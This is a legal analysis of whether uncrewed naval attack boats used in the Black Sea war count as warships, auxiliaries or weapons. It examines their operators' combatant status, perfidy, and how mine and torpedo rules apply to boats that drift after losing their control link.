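It is less clear whether a boat that selects and attacks a target by itself is "under the command" of an officer, as a warship must be. Liivoja and Massingham, in *Command and the Future of Autonomous Military Platforms*, applied the standard rules for interpreting treaties to that phrase. They found that armed forces understand it in different ways and that its context and purpose do not settle its meaning. They then turned to the drafting history and later state practice, which supported a loose test under which a commander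 need not oversee every decision, as long as the system is fulfilling the commander's intent.

Imura allows less autonomy. He holds that an officer commands only if aware of what happens under that command, so a boat can be a warship only if a human is in or on the loop. This has the awkward result that a boat could lose its status halfway through an attack because jamming had cut the link. The intent test is also awkward, because a boat that rams the wrong ship has departed from its commander's intent and would stop being a warship at that moment. It seems more sensible to judge command by the orders, limits and supervision that an officer sets for the whole mission, though no treaty or court has said so.

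### Could software be the commander?

*From technology to law* considers whether software could be the officer that Article 29 requires. Only persons can belong to armed forces, so a program would first need legal personality, then a state commission and an entry in the official records. No program has these, and the paper concludes that a fully autonomous boat fails the command condition.

Software surely cannot be a commanding officer, but that rules out an uncrewed boat as a warship only if no human can fill the role. Under the 2025 second edition of the Newport Manual, as James Kraska summarizes it for the Lieber Institute, a vessel that "operates independently of human decision-making" may still have a commanding officer and a crew, who serve ashore or on another ship. Cheema and Sarandinaki similarly argue that the master of an autonomous vessel is whoever the state appoints. That person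 is responsible for the vessel, just as a captain is responsible for a crewed ship that runs aground.

This identifies someone to blame, but it doesn't show that the person commands anything. A sleeping captain can be woken and change the ship's course, while an officer ashore can do nothing about a boat that no longer receives signals. The Newport wording is even harder to reconcile with the requirement that a warship have a crew. Imura accepts remote crews, but doubts that a vessel has a crew in any sense if nobody takes part in operating it after it leaves.

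### Two readings of "manned"

On the strict reading, a warship needs people on board. Schmitt and Goddard base this reading on the plain text and conclude that uncrewed craft cannot at present be warships, even if they are ships. They add that the criteria may become less strict over time. *From technology to law* goes further and calls physical presence an explicit requirement, which overstates the case, since the words "on board" do not appear in Article 29. Still, ordinary usage favours the strict reading. Even Imura, who reaches the opposite conclusion, concedes that people generally understand "manned" to mean a crew aboard.

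The strict reading also has a purpose. *From technology to law* connects the crew to the idea that a warship embodies the sovereignty of its state, and argues that a disciplined crew on board implies a clear chain of command. It warns that if operational convenience can override the treaty's criteria, states will classify their craft "at will". The argument has some merit, because other navies can often see whether a ship has sailors on it but not whether a lieutenant is in a control room 500 kilometres away.

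On the broad reading, a crew can man a ship remotely. The US *Commander's Handbook* takes this position explicitly, and the Newport Manual agrees. The Handbook still requires a commissioned officer and a disciplined crew, but doesn't assume they are aboard. Cheema and Sarandinaki defend this reading by arguing that the definition of a warship serves three purposes: it links a state to the acts of vessels with special rights, lets others know what those vessels may lawfully do, and distinguishes them from civilian ships. A remote crew under naval discipline can serve all three. They also treat UNCLOS as a living instrument that lawyers should interpret in light of new technology.

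History gives this argument some support. Marine Technology News says the drafters assumed crews would be present and did not set out to ensure it. Nasu and Letts find no evidence that the states of 1907 meant to exclude uncrewed craft, because the issue did not arise. But if the drafters never thought about uncrewed ships, they did not decide to include them either. A lawyer can use a treaty's purpose to choose between the possible meanings of a word, but it is doubtful that "manned" can describe a boat operated remotely. People say that a control room is manned, but they rarely say it of the machine controlled from that room.

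Supporters of the broad reading sometimes compare uncrewed boats to submarines. The Lieber Institute's *Vessels of War* notes that submarines once seemed to present a similarly new problem, and that after long debate states required the people controlling them to follow the existing law. The comparison shows that an old category can include a new kind of craft, but it does not help interpret the disputed word, since submarines had crews on board.

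The strict reading fits the text of Article 29 better. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, later practice also counts if it establishes that the parties agree on what a treaty means. If enough states treated remotely crewed vessels as warships and others accepted it, Article 29 would come to include them without a change in wording.

### What states have done

The United States has moved furthest toward treating uncrewed vessels as warships. It called uncrewed systems "craft" with sovereign immunity in its 2007 handbook and kept that term in the 2017 edition. Parmley and Pedrozo, writing for the Lieber Institute, explain that the 2022 edition allows the navy to designate some of them as warships, and that the Chief of Naval Operations, the navy's senior officer, makes that decision. A vessel that could meet the conditions therefore becomes a warship only when someone with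 the authority designates it as one.

Australia's naval classification manual more cautiously lists remote and autonomous systems as "naval vessels", a category that includes warships but also vessels not designed for combat. The German navy's 2002 handbook addressed only immunity, which it granted to uncrewed systems controlled from a ship that has immunity. Several states' regulations classify uncrewed surface craft as vessels, which helps establish whether a boat is a ship but does little to establish whether it is a warship.

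Ukraine has more combat experience with these boats than any other country. It has apparently not registered them as ships, though naval registers are seldom public. The Newport Manual observes that neither Ukraine nor Russia has indicated whether it regards its boats as vessels, weapons or both. Both states may prefer to stay silent because a public position could bind them later, for example if the other side invoked it.

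The US Navy has a clear policy, but most states have said nothing, and that is not enough to change the meaning of Article 29. The International Court of Justice looks for extensive and virtually uniform practice before it recognises a new customary rule. The United States is also not a party to UNCLOS, so its practice cannot by itself show what the treaty's parties agree on. It can contribute to customary law, but other states would have to follow.

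Expert support for the broad reading is growing, though within a small circle. In 2020 Nasu and Letts deliberately took no side and described the matter as unsettled until practice developed. Letts later co-wrote the Newport Manual, which adopts the broad reading. In Defense One, its authors criticised the San Remo Manual for failing to foresee "unmanned and autonomous warships", a phrase that assumes an uncrewed vessel can be a warship. Liu, at RSIS, would let each state classify its drones case by case, which is roughly what happens now and what *From technology to law* warns against.

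### What the status would bring

Warship status has a limited effect in peacetime because other government ships have most of the same rights. The table follows the analysis in Schmitt and Goddard and in Nasu and Letts. We assume that a boat in either of the first two columns counts as a ship.

| Right | Warship | Other government ship | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immunity from other states in peacetime | Yes | Yes, on non-commercial service | At most as state property |
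| Innocent passage | Yes, though some coastal states demand notice or permission | Yes | No |
| Seizing pirate ships, hot pursuit | Yes | Yes, if marked and authorised | No |
| Attack in war | Yes | No | The state may attack with it |
| Visit, search and capture in war | Yes | No | No |

Sovereign immunity means that other states may not board, seize or otherwise interfere with the vessel. On 15 December 2016, Chinese forces took an American underwater glider that the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was recovering in the South China Sea. The Pentagon called the glider a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it within days. Nasu and Letts think China had no right to seize US government property, whatever its classification. The immunity does not apply between enemies in wartime, so each side may destroy the other's boats or keep them as booty.

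Calling an uncrewed boat a warship might, however, make a peacetime clash more serious. According to *From technology to law*, violence against a warship can amount to an armed attack, which entitles the flag state to use force in self-defence, while the destruction of a mere weapon ordinarily would not. Baird Maritime's *Unmanned vessels*, an opinion piece on the South China Sea, asks whether a state could invoke self-defence when nobody had died. No court has decided this question for an uncrewed ship.

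Innocent passage is the right of foreign ships to cross a country's territorial sea, provided they do not threaten its peace, good order or security. The ship must keep moving and may not practise with weapons or launch military devices. A boat only has to be a ship to have this right, so one that does not qualify as a warship because it has no crew can still have it. If the boat is classed as a weapon instead, its presence in another state's territorial sea without consent violates that state's sovereignty.

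Even if a craft that can start a lethal attack by itself is recognised as a warship, Nasu and Letts expect some coastal states to regard its passage as inherently threatening and to use their powers under UNCLOS to stop it. They also warn that if some states widen the definition of a warship unilaterally, more coastal states may begin to restrict ordinary crewed warships. Such restrictions would hurt large navies most, although these navies also benefit most from the broader definition.

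The greatest difference comes in war, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights. This restriction matters less for attacks; if the boat is a weapon, the right to use it belongs to the state, as with a torpedo. It matters more for visit, search and capture, which involve taking control of someone else's ship, sometimes a neutral one. These are also the hardest operations for an uncrewed boat to carry out. It can order a freighter to stop, but it has no boarding party to read the papers or open the hold. A crewed warship could use the boat as a tool in such an operation, but Schmitt and Goddard explain that the crewed ship would then be exercising the right.

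*Vessels of War* argues that belligerent acts should not be reserved for warships if they are otherwise legal, because modern ships already fire on orders and sensor data from people hundreds of miles away. This change would make Article 29 much less important for attacks. The argument is less convincing for capture, where the master of a merchant ship needs to know that the vessel giving orders has the right to give them.

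### Three boats

A Magura V5 with an explosive bow, the type that sank the *Sergey Kotov*, is not a warship on the strict reading because it has no crew aboard. On the broad reading it could in principle be one, if its operator is under military discipline and an officer is in command. The Newport Manual, however, classes explosive one-way boats as weapons. *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 does not require that a ship be meant to return, and that the manual never explains why this should matter. The lack of a designation is a stronger reason to deny the Magura warship status. On the American approach, an eligible craft becomes a warship when the state designates it, and there is no sign that Ukraine has done so.

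A boat that fires and returns is a closer case. Suppose the Ukrainian Navy put a missile-armed boat on its list of warships, marked it and assigned it a commissioned officer and a remote crew. The United States would have difficulty denying that the boat was a warship, but a state that follows the strict reading would still deny it. The disagreement would matter if the remote crew used the boat to order an enemy merchant ship to stop. A merchant ship that refuses a lawful order from a warship may become a target, but if the boat has no right of visit, the merchant ship's master can argue that there was no lawful order to refuse.

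Large uncrewed ships look the most like warships, and applying the legal definition of a warship to them gives the oddest results. *Sea Hunter*, a 40-metre American trimaran, is clearly a ship. It was designed to follow submarines for months while a human supervised and could intervene. In late 2023 it crossed the Western Pacific with three other prototypes, which the US Navy controlled sometimes from California and sometimes from another ship. Two of the four, *Ranger* and *Mariner*, reportedly had a civilian master on the bridge and a red button that stopped the ship and switched it to manual control.

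Cheema and Sarandinaki think that this civilian could prevent such a ship from qualifying as a warship. Civilians commonly command naval support ships, and a naval officer ashore is hardly in full command if a civilian aboard can override the officer's orders. A navy that relies on the broad reading may therefore have a better claim with no one on the bridge than with a civilian there. Under the strict reading, *From technology to law* accepts that a drone could qualify if it carried only a crew to operate its guns, so the presence of a few naval gunners could determine whether it is a warship, even if they had no part in steering it.

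## Auxiliaries, launching ships and the people who operate the boats

Navies use many vessels that are not warships, such as troop transports, survey ships and tankers that refuel the fleet at sea. Under the International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual, these are auxiliary vessels if the armed forces own or exclusively control them and use them "for the time being on government non-commercial service". The definition does not require a commander, a crew or national marks, so it might cover an uncrewed boat that does not qualify as a warship because it has no crew aboard.

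The state owns customs cutters and police launches, but the armed forces do not control them, so the San Remo Manual treats them as neither auxiliaries nor merchant ships. Germany's military manual instead counts any state-run ship with a civilian crew as an auxiliary while it performs services for the navy. The first edition of the Newport Manual required a civilian master, while the second says only that auxiliaries "usually" have one. A boat with a naval operator ashore can be an auxiliary under the San Remo wording and probably under the current Newport wording, but could hardly be one under the German wording. The only treaty that defines auxiliaries, the 1936 Montreux Convention, does so only to regulate passage through the Turkish Straits.

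### A target without the right to attack

An enemy may attack an auxiliary on the same terms as a warship, without first stopping or searching it, whereas a merchant ship is a civilian object until its use makes it a military objective. An auxiliary has no general right to attack, but it may carry weapons to defend itself and may support warships with fuel, ammunition or repairs.

In *With One Hand Tied*, David Lee, a US Navy commander who taught at the Stockton Center, argues for ending this asymmetry. He traces it to a bargain from before the First World War. Merchant ships stayed out of the fighting, and in return warships generally had to search them and get their crews to safety before destroying them. During the war, these searches put German submarines in danger, and the belligerents began to treat all merchant ships as targets. Merchant ships lost their protection but were still banned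 from attacking. Lee would let an auxiliary attack whenever the people aboard who carry out the attack have the right to fight.

The ban still has a purpose, because reserving belligerent rights for warships makes accountability clear and helps protect civilian vessels from mistaken attack, as Liu points out in the RSIS commentary on maritime drones. Many auxiliaries look like merchant ships, and if a naval tanker could open fire, a captain would have reason to fear every tanker nearby. Lee is proposing a change in the law and accepts that the US Navy follows the existing rule.

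For an uncrewed boat, the main drawback of being an auxiliary is that it has no right to attack. Being open to attack matters less, since nobody is aboard to be killed. An armed boat can be an auxiliary if, for example, it carries supplies to an island garrison and has a machine gun to fend off drones. But a Magura V5 with a ramming charge could not lawfully carry out its attack as an auxiliary. Oddly, a state may attack with a warship or with a weapon, but not with a vessel that falls between the two. A government that wants to use its boats in combat therefore has good reason to avoid calling them auxiliaries.

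The US *Commander's Handbook on the Law of Naval Operations* (2022) lists surface warfare and "time-critical strike" among the lawful uses of uncrewed craft, and does not restrict the list to craft that the navy has designated as warships. It therefore leaves open the possibility of using other uncrewed craft to attack.

In *What's in a name?*, a presentation on the Black Sea attacks, Commander Caroline Tuckett, a Royal Navy lawyer, starts instead from what a navy needs the craft to do. She suggests treating a system as a boat or equipment if it does not operate independently of a warship or auxiliary. An independent system that needs full navigational rights should be a warship if it also needs belligerent rights, and an auxiliary if it does not. This helps a navy decide how to register a new craft, but is less useful for judging an enemy's boat, which may need rights it does not have.

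### Scouts and radio relays

Some uncrewed boats carry only cameras, radar or radio equipment. According to Kraska's summary for the Lieber Institute, the second edition of the Newport Manual allows auxiliaries to provide "sensor or weather information" for an attack, but not to take part in its "command or control". Under this rule, an uncrewed auxiliary may film a harbour entrance and send the pictures to headquarters, or measure the waves before a raid, but it may not choose a target and direct other boats towards it.

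A relay boat, which passes an operator's steering commands to an attack boat out of direct radio range, is harder to classify. Read literally, the Newport wording might forbid relaying, since nobody could control the attack boat without it. But the relay boat makes no decisions and does the same job as a radio mast on shore. It seems better to treat relaying as support, and to say that the boat goes beyond support when its own software starts to assign targets.

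Staying within the Newport limit does not protect the boat from attack. Under the San Remo Manual, even an enemy merchant ship may become a military objective by doing reconnaissance or communications work for the armed forces.

### Small craft and their parent force

Warships carry small boats that navies do not individually designate as warships. *Status of boats*, a rule in the US Code of Federal Regulations, makes a boat legally part of the ship or aircraft it belongs to. In a port where war exists or threatens, the captain must put a competent person in charge of any boat that leaves the ship and keep the boat's nationality evident.

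Under the U.S. Navy handbook, the status of small craft doesn't depend on the vessel that launches them, and the rule includes craft launched from land. If a boat took the status of its parent ship, a boat launched from an auxiliary would have no right to attack, because the auxiliary has none, and a boat launched from a beach would have no parent ship. However, the handbook's passage concerns immunity and navigation, so it doesn't settle whether such a boat may attack.

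The Newport Manual goes further. Its examples, as Kraska describes them, include small craft that special forces use in attacks and craft used for visit and search, "even though they have not been formally designated as warships". Attack and visit and search are belligerent rights, so the craft must derive them from the armed force that uses them. If the same reasoning applied to uncrewed boats, a navy would not have to designate each one. But a special forces inflatable carries uniformed people who have the right to fight, so the comparison works only if an operator ashore can take their place. The reasoning also does not cover one-way explosive boats, which the manual classes as weapons.

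### Ships that launch the boats

If a target is beyond a boat's range, a ship has to carry the boat part of the way. The long-range attack at Benghazi in November 2026 makes such ships a practical concern, since neither Russia nor Ukraine has a Mediterranean coast.

An auxiliary may transport attack boats, just as it may transport troops or ammunition, but its right to launch them is more doubtful. Lowering an armed boat into the water at the start of its attack is closer to firing a torpedo than to delivering ammunition. If the operator is also aboard, the auxiliary is helping to control the attack, which goes beyond what the Newport Manual allows.

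Under the San Remo Manual, an enemy merchant ship can become a military objective just by carrying military materials, so a freighter with attack boats in its hold may be a target before it launches any. Launching them at an enemy ship is a belligerent act, which makes the case for attacking the freighter clearer. The definition of a military objective also covers intended future use, so the freighter may still be a target while sailing home empty if it is going to fetch more boats. It regains its protection if it goes back to carrying grain for civilians.

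A neutral-flagged freighter has extra protection while it only carries the boats. Before attacking it, the attacker must bring the passengers and crew to safety if that is feasible, and must give a warning if circumstances permit. These conditions no longer apply if the freighter launches the boats for one side, although the ordinary rules on precautions still do.

A state can give a merchant ship the right to launch attacks by converting it into a warship. Hague Convention VII sets conditions for this that later became part of the general definition of a warship. It also requires the converted ship to obey the laws of war, and the state to announce the conversion in its list of warships as soon as possible. As Lee points out, the convention requires no physical alterations, so an ordinary container ship could qualify. In 1907 governments could not agree on whether a state may convert a ship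 on the high seas, or turn it back into a merchant ship during the same war, so the convention settles neither question.

The US Army reclassified some of its watercraft, including larger landing craft, from "public vessels" to "vessels of war", and the Coast Guard recorded the change in their tonnage certificates (U.S. Coast Guard, 2025). But a certificate does not by itself give a vessel a commissioned commander. A launching ship that passes as an ordinary freighter would face a bigger obstacle in the duty to announce its conversion to a warship, because the announcement would reveal its purpose.

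Unless a merchant ship is converted into a warship, its crew risk being punished as illegal combatants if they launch attack boats. Lee recalls that Germany executed a British merchant captain on this ground during the First World War for trying to ram a submarine. A crew that sent attack boats against a distant harbour would find it much harder to plead self-defence than a captain who rammed a submarine to escape.

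### Security officers and contractors

An operator ashore does not share the boat's status and so needs a legal status of their own. The status of operators in the Ukrainian Navy is fairly clear, as is that of operators in HUR, the Defence Ministry's intelligence directorate, if they are serving military personnel. The status of Sea Baby operators is less clear because Ukraine's Security Service, the SBU, runs that boat. Ukrainian law describes the SBU as a special-purpose state body with law-enforcement functions and places it under the president. The SBU employs both civilians and people with military rank. Not all of its targets have been military. The Lieber Institute's *The Ukrainian Attacks Against Gambian-Flagged Oil Tankers in the Black Sea* (2025) describes Sea Baby strikes on the tankers *Kairos* and *Virat*.

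Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, which binds both Russia and Ukraine, defines a state's armed forces as all organised armed units under a command responsible to that state, with an internal disciplinary system that enforces the law of war. Their members, apart from medical and religious personnel, are combatants and have the right to take a direct part in hostilities. An SBU unit that carries out attacks under state command probably counts as part of the armed forces under this definition, whichever part of the government it belongs to.

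But Article 43 also requires a state that incorporates an armed law-enforcement agency into its armed forces to notify the other side. This suggests that such an agency does not become part of the armed forces automatically. If Ukraine has given no notice about the SBU, Russia could argue that SBU officers are still police. The argument is not conclusive, because the article does not make combatant status depend on notice. The same test would apply to the FSB if its personnel operated attack boats for Russia.

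If Russia captures an SBU operator who is a combatant, it must treat the operator as a prisoner of war. It may not punish the operator for lawfully sinking a warship, though it may try the operator for war crimes. In return for this protection, combatants are lawful targets even when they are not attacking anyone, such as when they are asleep in their barracks. An operator who is not a combatant is a civilian taking a direct part in hostilities. Russia may attack such an operator only during that participation, but after capture it may prosecute the operator under its criminal law even if the boat hit a lawful target.

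A warship needs a disciplined crew, and *From technology to law* concludes that the crew's members must belong to the armed forces, so a boat crewed only by contractors does not qualify.

Whether a contractor takes a direct part in hostilities depends on the work they do. ICRC guidance from 2009, which not all states accept, sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations, or to kill or injure protected people or destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, and it must be meant to support one side against the other. Steering a boat into a ship meets all three, however far away the operator is. Loading the charge for a particular raid probably does too, but building boats in a factory does not.

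The Newport Manual would let an auxiliary supply sensor data giving a ship's location for an attack. But a civilian technician who sends that data for a particular attack is probably taking a direct part in hostilities, and would then lose protection from attack even though the vessel was acting lawfully.

Contractors who accompany the armed forces with their authorisation are entitled to prisoner-of-war status under the Third Geneva Convention, but that status does not give them a right to fight. The Newport Manual's second edition gives the same status to crew members of non-commercial government ships who are not combatants. A state can avoid most of these problems by enlisting its contractors before they operate the boats.

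### False flags and feigned protection

Attack boats depend on surprise, and the law allows a good deal of it. Painting a boat grey or approaching at night is a lawful ruse, because it hides the boat without suggesting that the enemy must spare it. Under the San Remo Manual, perfidy means leading an enemy to believe that the law protects someone or something, intending to betray that trust. Examples include attacking while posing as a civilian or neutral vessel, or while feigning distress.

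Warships and auxiliaries may sail under a false flag but may not attack while flying it. They may never pose as hospital ships, coastal rescue craft, passenger ships carrying civilians, or ships on humanitarian missions. Military aircraft may never feign civilian or neutral status, so an aerial drone launched from an attack boat is subject to a stricter rule than the boat.

In November 1941 the German raider *Kormoran*, a converted merchant ship, posed as a Dutch freighter as the Australian cruiser *Sydney* approached. Its survivors said it lowered the Dutch flag and raised the German one before firing. A modern launching ship would also have to drop its disguise before attacking. If it broadcast the identity of a neutral freighter while sending out boats to attack, it would be feigning neutral status. Switching off its identification transmitter would hide the ship without making a false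 claim.

The ban on perfidy applies to the act, whatever the boat's status, so a state would gain little by calling its boats weapons and arguing that the flag rule, which mentions only warships and auxiliaries, does not cover them. Ukraine's first prototype did not feign protected status merely by having a fishing-boat hull. It would have done so if the engineers had left a cabin and nets in place so that a patrol ship would mistake it for one of the small coastal fishing vessels that are exempt from attack. Additional Protocol I bans perfidy only when it is used to kill, injure or capture an adversary, a limit that the San Remo Manual's ban does not have. A disguised boat that destroyed another uncrewed boat would therefore not breach the Protocol's ban.

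## The boat as a weapon: reviews, mines and torpedoes

The right to attack a ship with a torpedo belongs to the state that fires it, and it does not matter that the torpedo has no crew and flies no flag. Several lawyers apply the same reasoning to boats that explode against a hull. They class such a boat as a means of warfare, a term that covers weapons and weapon systems, and hold that the belligerent rights belong to the state that sends it.

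In the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's "Suicide Drone Boats" and International Law* (2023), published three months after the raid on Sevastopol, Commander Charles Layne of the US Naval War College argued that the boats were means of warfare because Ukraine had used them for an attack in the sense of Additional Protocol I. Layne also argued that they were not ships, because UNCLOS leaves each state to set its own conditions for registering ships and Ukraine had apparently registered none of them. This second argument is weaker, because UNCLOS has rules on ships without nationality, so a craft can evidently be a ship without being registered. But it matters to Layne's case, because Layne thinks Ukraine would have committed an internationally wrongful act by attacking with the boats if it had registered them as ships and not designated them as warships.

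Another argument reaches the same result without denying that the boats are ships. Nasu and Letts begin their history of uncrewed systems with fireships, old vessels that navies filled with gunpowder, set alight and let drift into an enemy formation. A fireship was both a ship and a munition. *From technology to law* treats "warship" and "means of warfare" as mutually exclusive categories, but a craft could still be an ordinary ship by construction and a weapon by use. No court has decided whether the rule that only warships may attack would apply to such a craft.

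Ukraine's own position is hard to establish. Geneva Call's *The Use of Unmanned Systems in Armed Conflicts* (2025), a set of guidelines that draws on Ukrainian legislation, defines an unmanned system as "a type of weapon, military or special equipment". That fits the weapon classification, although "equipment" is broad enough to include an unarmed camera boat. The UN's register of arms transfers also supports that classification. *Changing Tides in Maritime Warfare* (2025), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), states that armed uncrewed craft fall outside the register's "Warships" category because they are far below 500 tonnes and generally cannot launch missiles or torpedoes. But states created the register to make arms transfers more transparent, so its categories are poor evidence of what Article 29 means.

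### Expendable boats in the Newport Manual

Section 6.7 of the Newport Manual's second edition classes the boats that Russia and Ukraine have sent against ships and bridges as weapons, rather than as uncrewed craft that could be warships. It describes them as "remotely controlled, explosive-laden, expendable". *From technology to law* objects that Article 29 contains no such test, and that objection applies to all three features.

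Expendability is the only feature left that could be decisive, since the manual accepts remotely commanded warships and most warships carry explosives. One could argue that a craft that destroys itself in its first attack hardly needs the commanding officer that a warship must have, because a navy commands a warship over months or years. But a navy can also expend a warship. The British destroyer *Campbeltown* was still a warship in March 1942 when, packed with explosives and meant to be lost, it rammed the dock gate at Saint-Nazaire, where it later blew up as planned.

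Expendability is a better test of whether a boat is a torpedo. Nasu and Letts expect the answer to depend on what the designers intended, so a craft built for a single use would probably count as a torpedo and a recoverable one would not. By this test, a Magura V5 with a ramming charge would be a torpedo, but a Sargan-3000 with a machine gun would not. A Sea Baby that carries both rockets and a charge could be classified either way, depending on the mission.

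Calling every uncrewed boat a weapon would not work either. As Liu points out for RSIS, an unarmed drone cannot sensibly be called a weapon, so a boat that carries only cameras would need another status.

### What the 1907 rules require

Both mines and torpedoes can endanger ships that have nothing to do with the war. The extensive use of mines in the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05 led governments to adopt Hague Convention VIII in 1907, mainly to protect merchant shipping. The convention bans three things:

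- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them loses control of them;
- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose;
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their target.

The treaty covers only "automatic" contact mines, which explode when a hull touches them. Navies have since built mines that respond to sound, magnetism or pressure, but the treaty's core principles have become customary law and guide the treatment of these newer types.

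The International Institute of Humanitarian Law's San Remo Manual restates these rules in paragraphs 78 to 92 and adds to them. The ordinary rules on choosing targets apply to missiles, even those fired from beyond the horizon. Torpedoes must sink or otherwise become harmless once they have "completed their run". A state may lay mines only if they neutralise themselves when they come loose or the state otherwise loses control of them. Free-floating mines must also be directed against a military objective and become harmless within an hour.

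Other paragraphs require the state that lays mines to record where they are and to give notice of armed mines unless they can detonate only against military objectives. The state may not mine neutral waters or cut them off from international waters, and it must have due regard for other users of the high seas, for instance by providing safe alternative routes. After the fighting it must do its utmost to remove its mines or make them harmless. Neutral states may clear unlawfully laid mines without breaching their neutrality.

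The rules on naval mines apply directly when an uncrewed boat lays mines, as SBU boats did before the corvette *Samum* was damaged in September 2023. These are ordinary mines, so the same duties to record, notify and remove apply whatever the boat's status.

### How far a boat resembles a torpedo

An explosive boat travels through the water under its own power to strike an enemy vessel, and if it misses, it can endanger civilian ships. Layne considers this the stronger argument, because the drafters of Hague Convention VIII wanted to protect shipping from such a hazard. But the convention does not define a torpedo, and its drafters had in mind weapons that nobody could steer after launch. Noone and Bēta make this objection in *The Legality of the Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems under International Law* (2024), an essay for the Center for Civil Liberties, a Ukrainian human rights organisation.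 They call applying the torpedo rule to steerable boats "questionable and unsettled".

The objection about steering is not very persuasive, because torpedoes can now be guided too. Nasu and Letts describe modern torpedoes with sonar seekers and with wires that let an operator control them. The 1994 San Remo Manual repeated the torpedo rule without an exception for guided types. If guidance does not exempt a torpedo from the rule, there seems little reason for it to exempt an uncrewed boat.

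It is harder to tell when an attack has ended with a boat than with a simple torpedo. The torpedo passes its target once, so a miss is obvious. A boat can turn round and try again, or wait behind a breakwater for another ship. Nasu and Letts note that it is uncertain when a self-guiding craft has missed or completed its run. The San Remo wording may suit a boat slightly better than the Hague wording, because a run could end when the operator abandons the attack, the fuel runs out or the link fails permanently. Under the Hague wording, a boat that drifts away before reaching a target has arguably not missed it.

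A torpedo has few ways of becoming harmless, and in practice it sinks. For boats, Layne suggests looking at whether the operator can steer the craft to a place where it can be recovered, or can defuse or detonate the charge remotely. All of these depend on a working link, so they are much less useful for a boat that has stopped responding than for one that has missed but still responds.

A Sargan-3000 meant to return is not a torpedo by design, but it may still drift into a shipping lane with ammunition aboard. For this reason, Nasu and Letts think the rule could be read in light of its purpose to cover recoverable boats. That reading would protect shipping better, but it would take "torpedo" far beyond its ordinary meaning.

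### How far a boat resembles a mine

The San Remo Manual's commentary defines a mine as an explosive charge placed in the water, or on or under the seabed, to damage ships or keep them out of an area. An attack boat under way does not fit this definition, because its operator sends it at a particular ship. Duties such as recording where a mine is laid also make little sense for a boat that keeps moving.

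An attack boat resembles a mine more closely when it is no longer under power. *From technology to law* imagines an armed boat that drifts with the current until its sensors detect a ship and set off the charge. Such a boat functions as a free-floating mine, and there is a good case for applying all the mine rules to it, including the one-hour limit. Meanwhile, some mines have become more like boats. The US Navy has one that travels to a chosen spot and waits there. Turkey's Malaman mine can reportedly identify and classify targets, and an operator can switch it on and off remotely.

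Nasu and Letts explain that modern mine law focuses more on how armed forces use a device than on how it works. This would favour treating a waiting boat as a mine, but they are unsure whether the approach extends to a craft with explosives built into it.

A boat that has lost its link is a harder case, because its owner never meant it to drift, yet it endangers passing ships much as a loose mine does. *From technology to law* therefore proposes that an uncrewed boat should neutralise itself within one hour after its operator loses control of it or, if the operator only supervises, loses oversight. A fully autonomous boat should do so within an hour of losing contact with its headquarters, and a one-way boat should do so after missing its target. The article presents all this as law that states ought to make, and no treaty or manual yet contains a one-hour limit for boats that lose their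 link.

The proposal has the advantage of a familiar standard, but a powered craft can travel much farther in an hour than a drifting mine. Layne cites a top speed of 50 miles per hour for Ukraine's early boats. If the engine keeps running after the link fails, such a boat could travel 80 kilometres in that hour, whereas a mine would drift a few kilometres at most. A limit for boats would have to account for movement as well as time. It would also have to distinguish a boat that is out of control from one following a planned route in radio silence, which the proposal does not do for autonomous craft.

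### Boats adrift

Uncrewed boats have come ashore or drifted into shipping lanes around the Black Sea since at least 2022, when one washed up near Sevastopol. A boat built on a jet ski reached the Turkish coast in 2024, according to Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Lost Magura Drone Destroyed in Turkey*. Daily Sabah's *Fishermen find unmanned sea vehicle in Black Sea's Trabzon* (2025) reported that Turkish fishermen found another boat near Trabzon on 30 September 2025 and brought it in, and that the authorities closed the local port. TWZ's *Explosive-Packed Ukrainian Drone Boat Found 900 Miles Away In Turkey* identified it as a Magura with its explosives still aboard. The regional governor said that writing on the boat showed it was Ukrainian, and experts from Istanbul chose to blow it up at sea. RBC-Ukraine's *Sea drone discovered off the coast of Türkiye* described a second find in the area about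 a week later.

Romanian navy divers destroyed a drifting boat 36 nautical miles east of the port of Constanța on 3 December 2025. The Ministry of National Defence's *A maritime drone has been neutralized in the Black Sea* identified it as a Sea Baby, a type run by Ukraine's SBU. The SBU replied the same day that it had not lost any, according to Dumitrescu's *Sea drone detected in Romanian territorial waters not ours, Ukraine says*. If the boat had been a warship, Romania would have been destroying another state's immune vessel outside its own territorial sea. Destroying the boat is easier to justify if it is classed as a weapon, and the San Remo rule on clearing unlawful mines offers a parallel. The danger to shipping is a better justification than either, because it does not depend on how the boat is classified.

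In May 2026 a fisherman found an uncrewed boat in a sea cave on the Greek island of Lefkada, in the Mediterranean. Martin (2026), in *Greek minister says mystery drone from a 'foreign state'*, reported that it carried explosives and that a Greek military source thought it resembled a Magura. A maritime security source suggested that it had drifted there after a signal failure or had been part of a larger shipment.

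The best-documented case is the explosion in Constanța, Romania's largest port, on 5 June 2026. Ukraine later confirmed to the Romanian defence ministry that it had lost control of four boats on 4 June, probably through Russian jamming (Popescu, *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones*, 2026). *MoND specifications*, from Romania's Ministry of National Defence, records that a boat was reported at Berth 78 at 06:20 and exploded at around 10:30. The authorities had cleared the area, and nobody was hurt. The berth was near an oil terminal (MarineLink, *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port*, 2026). The other three boats also blew themselves up, two at sea and one outside the port, according to a Romanian government statement (European Pravda, *Romanian authorities say Ukraine lost control of four maritime drones*, 2026).

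The two governments gave different accounts of the warning. The Ukrainian Navy said it had lost one boat and had given the Romanian authorities the information they needed to prevent casualties (Romania Insider, *Constanța Port drone explosion*, 2026). *Explosion of Ukrainian naval drone in Romania’s Constanța port triggers fresh tensions* (Ernst, 2026) reported that Ukraine told Romania about the four boats only after port staff had found one. Ernst also called the boat a Sea Baby, a type that belongs to the SBU, although it was the Navy that acknowledged the loss.

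On any of these accounts, the boat stayed dangerous for much longer than an hour. It exploded four hours after it was sighted and about a day after control was lost. If the free-floating mine rule applied to the boat, Ukraine would have breached it. The one-hour limit for boats is only a proposal, so the torpedo rule is a firmer basis for a complaint, on the argument that a one-way boat has completed its run once it has no operator. The jamming would be a weak excuse, because the mine rules depend on the loss of control, whatever caused it, and a navy that operates against Russia has to expect jamming.

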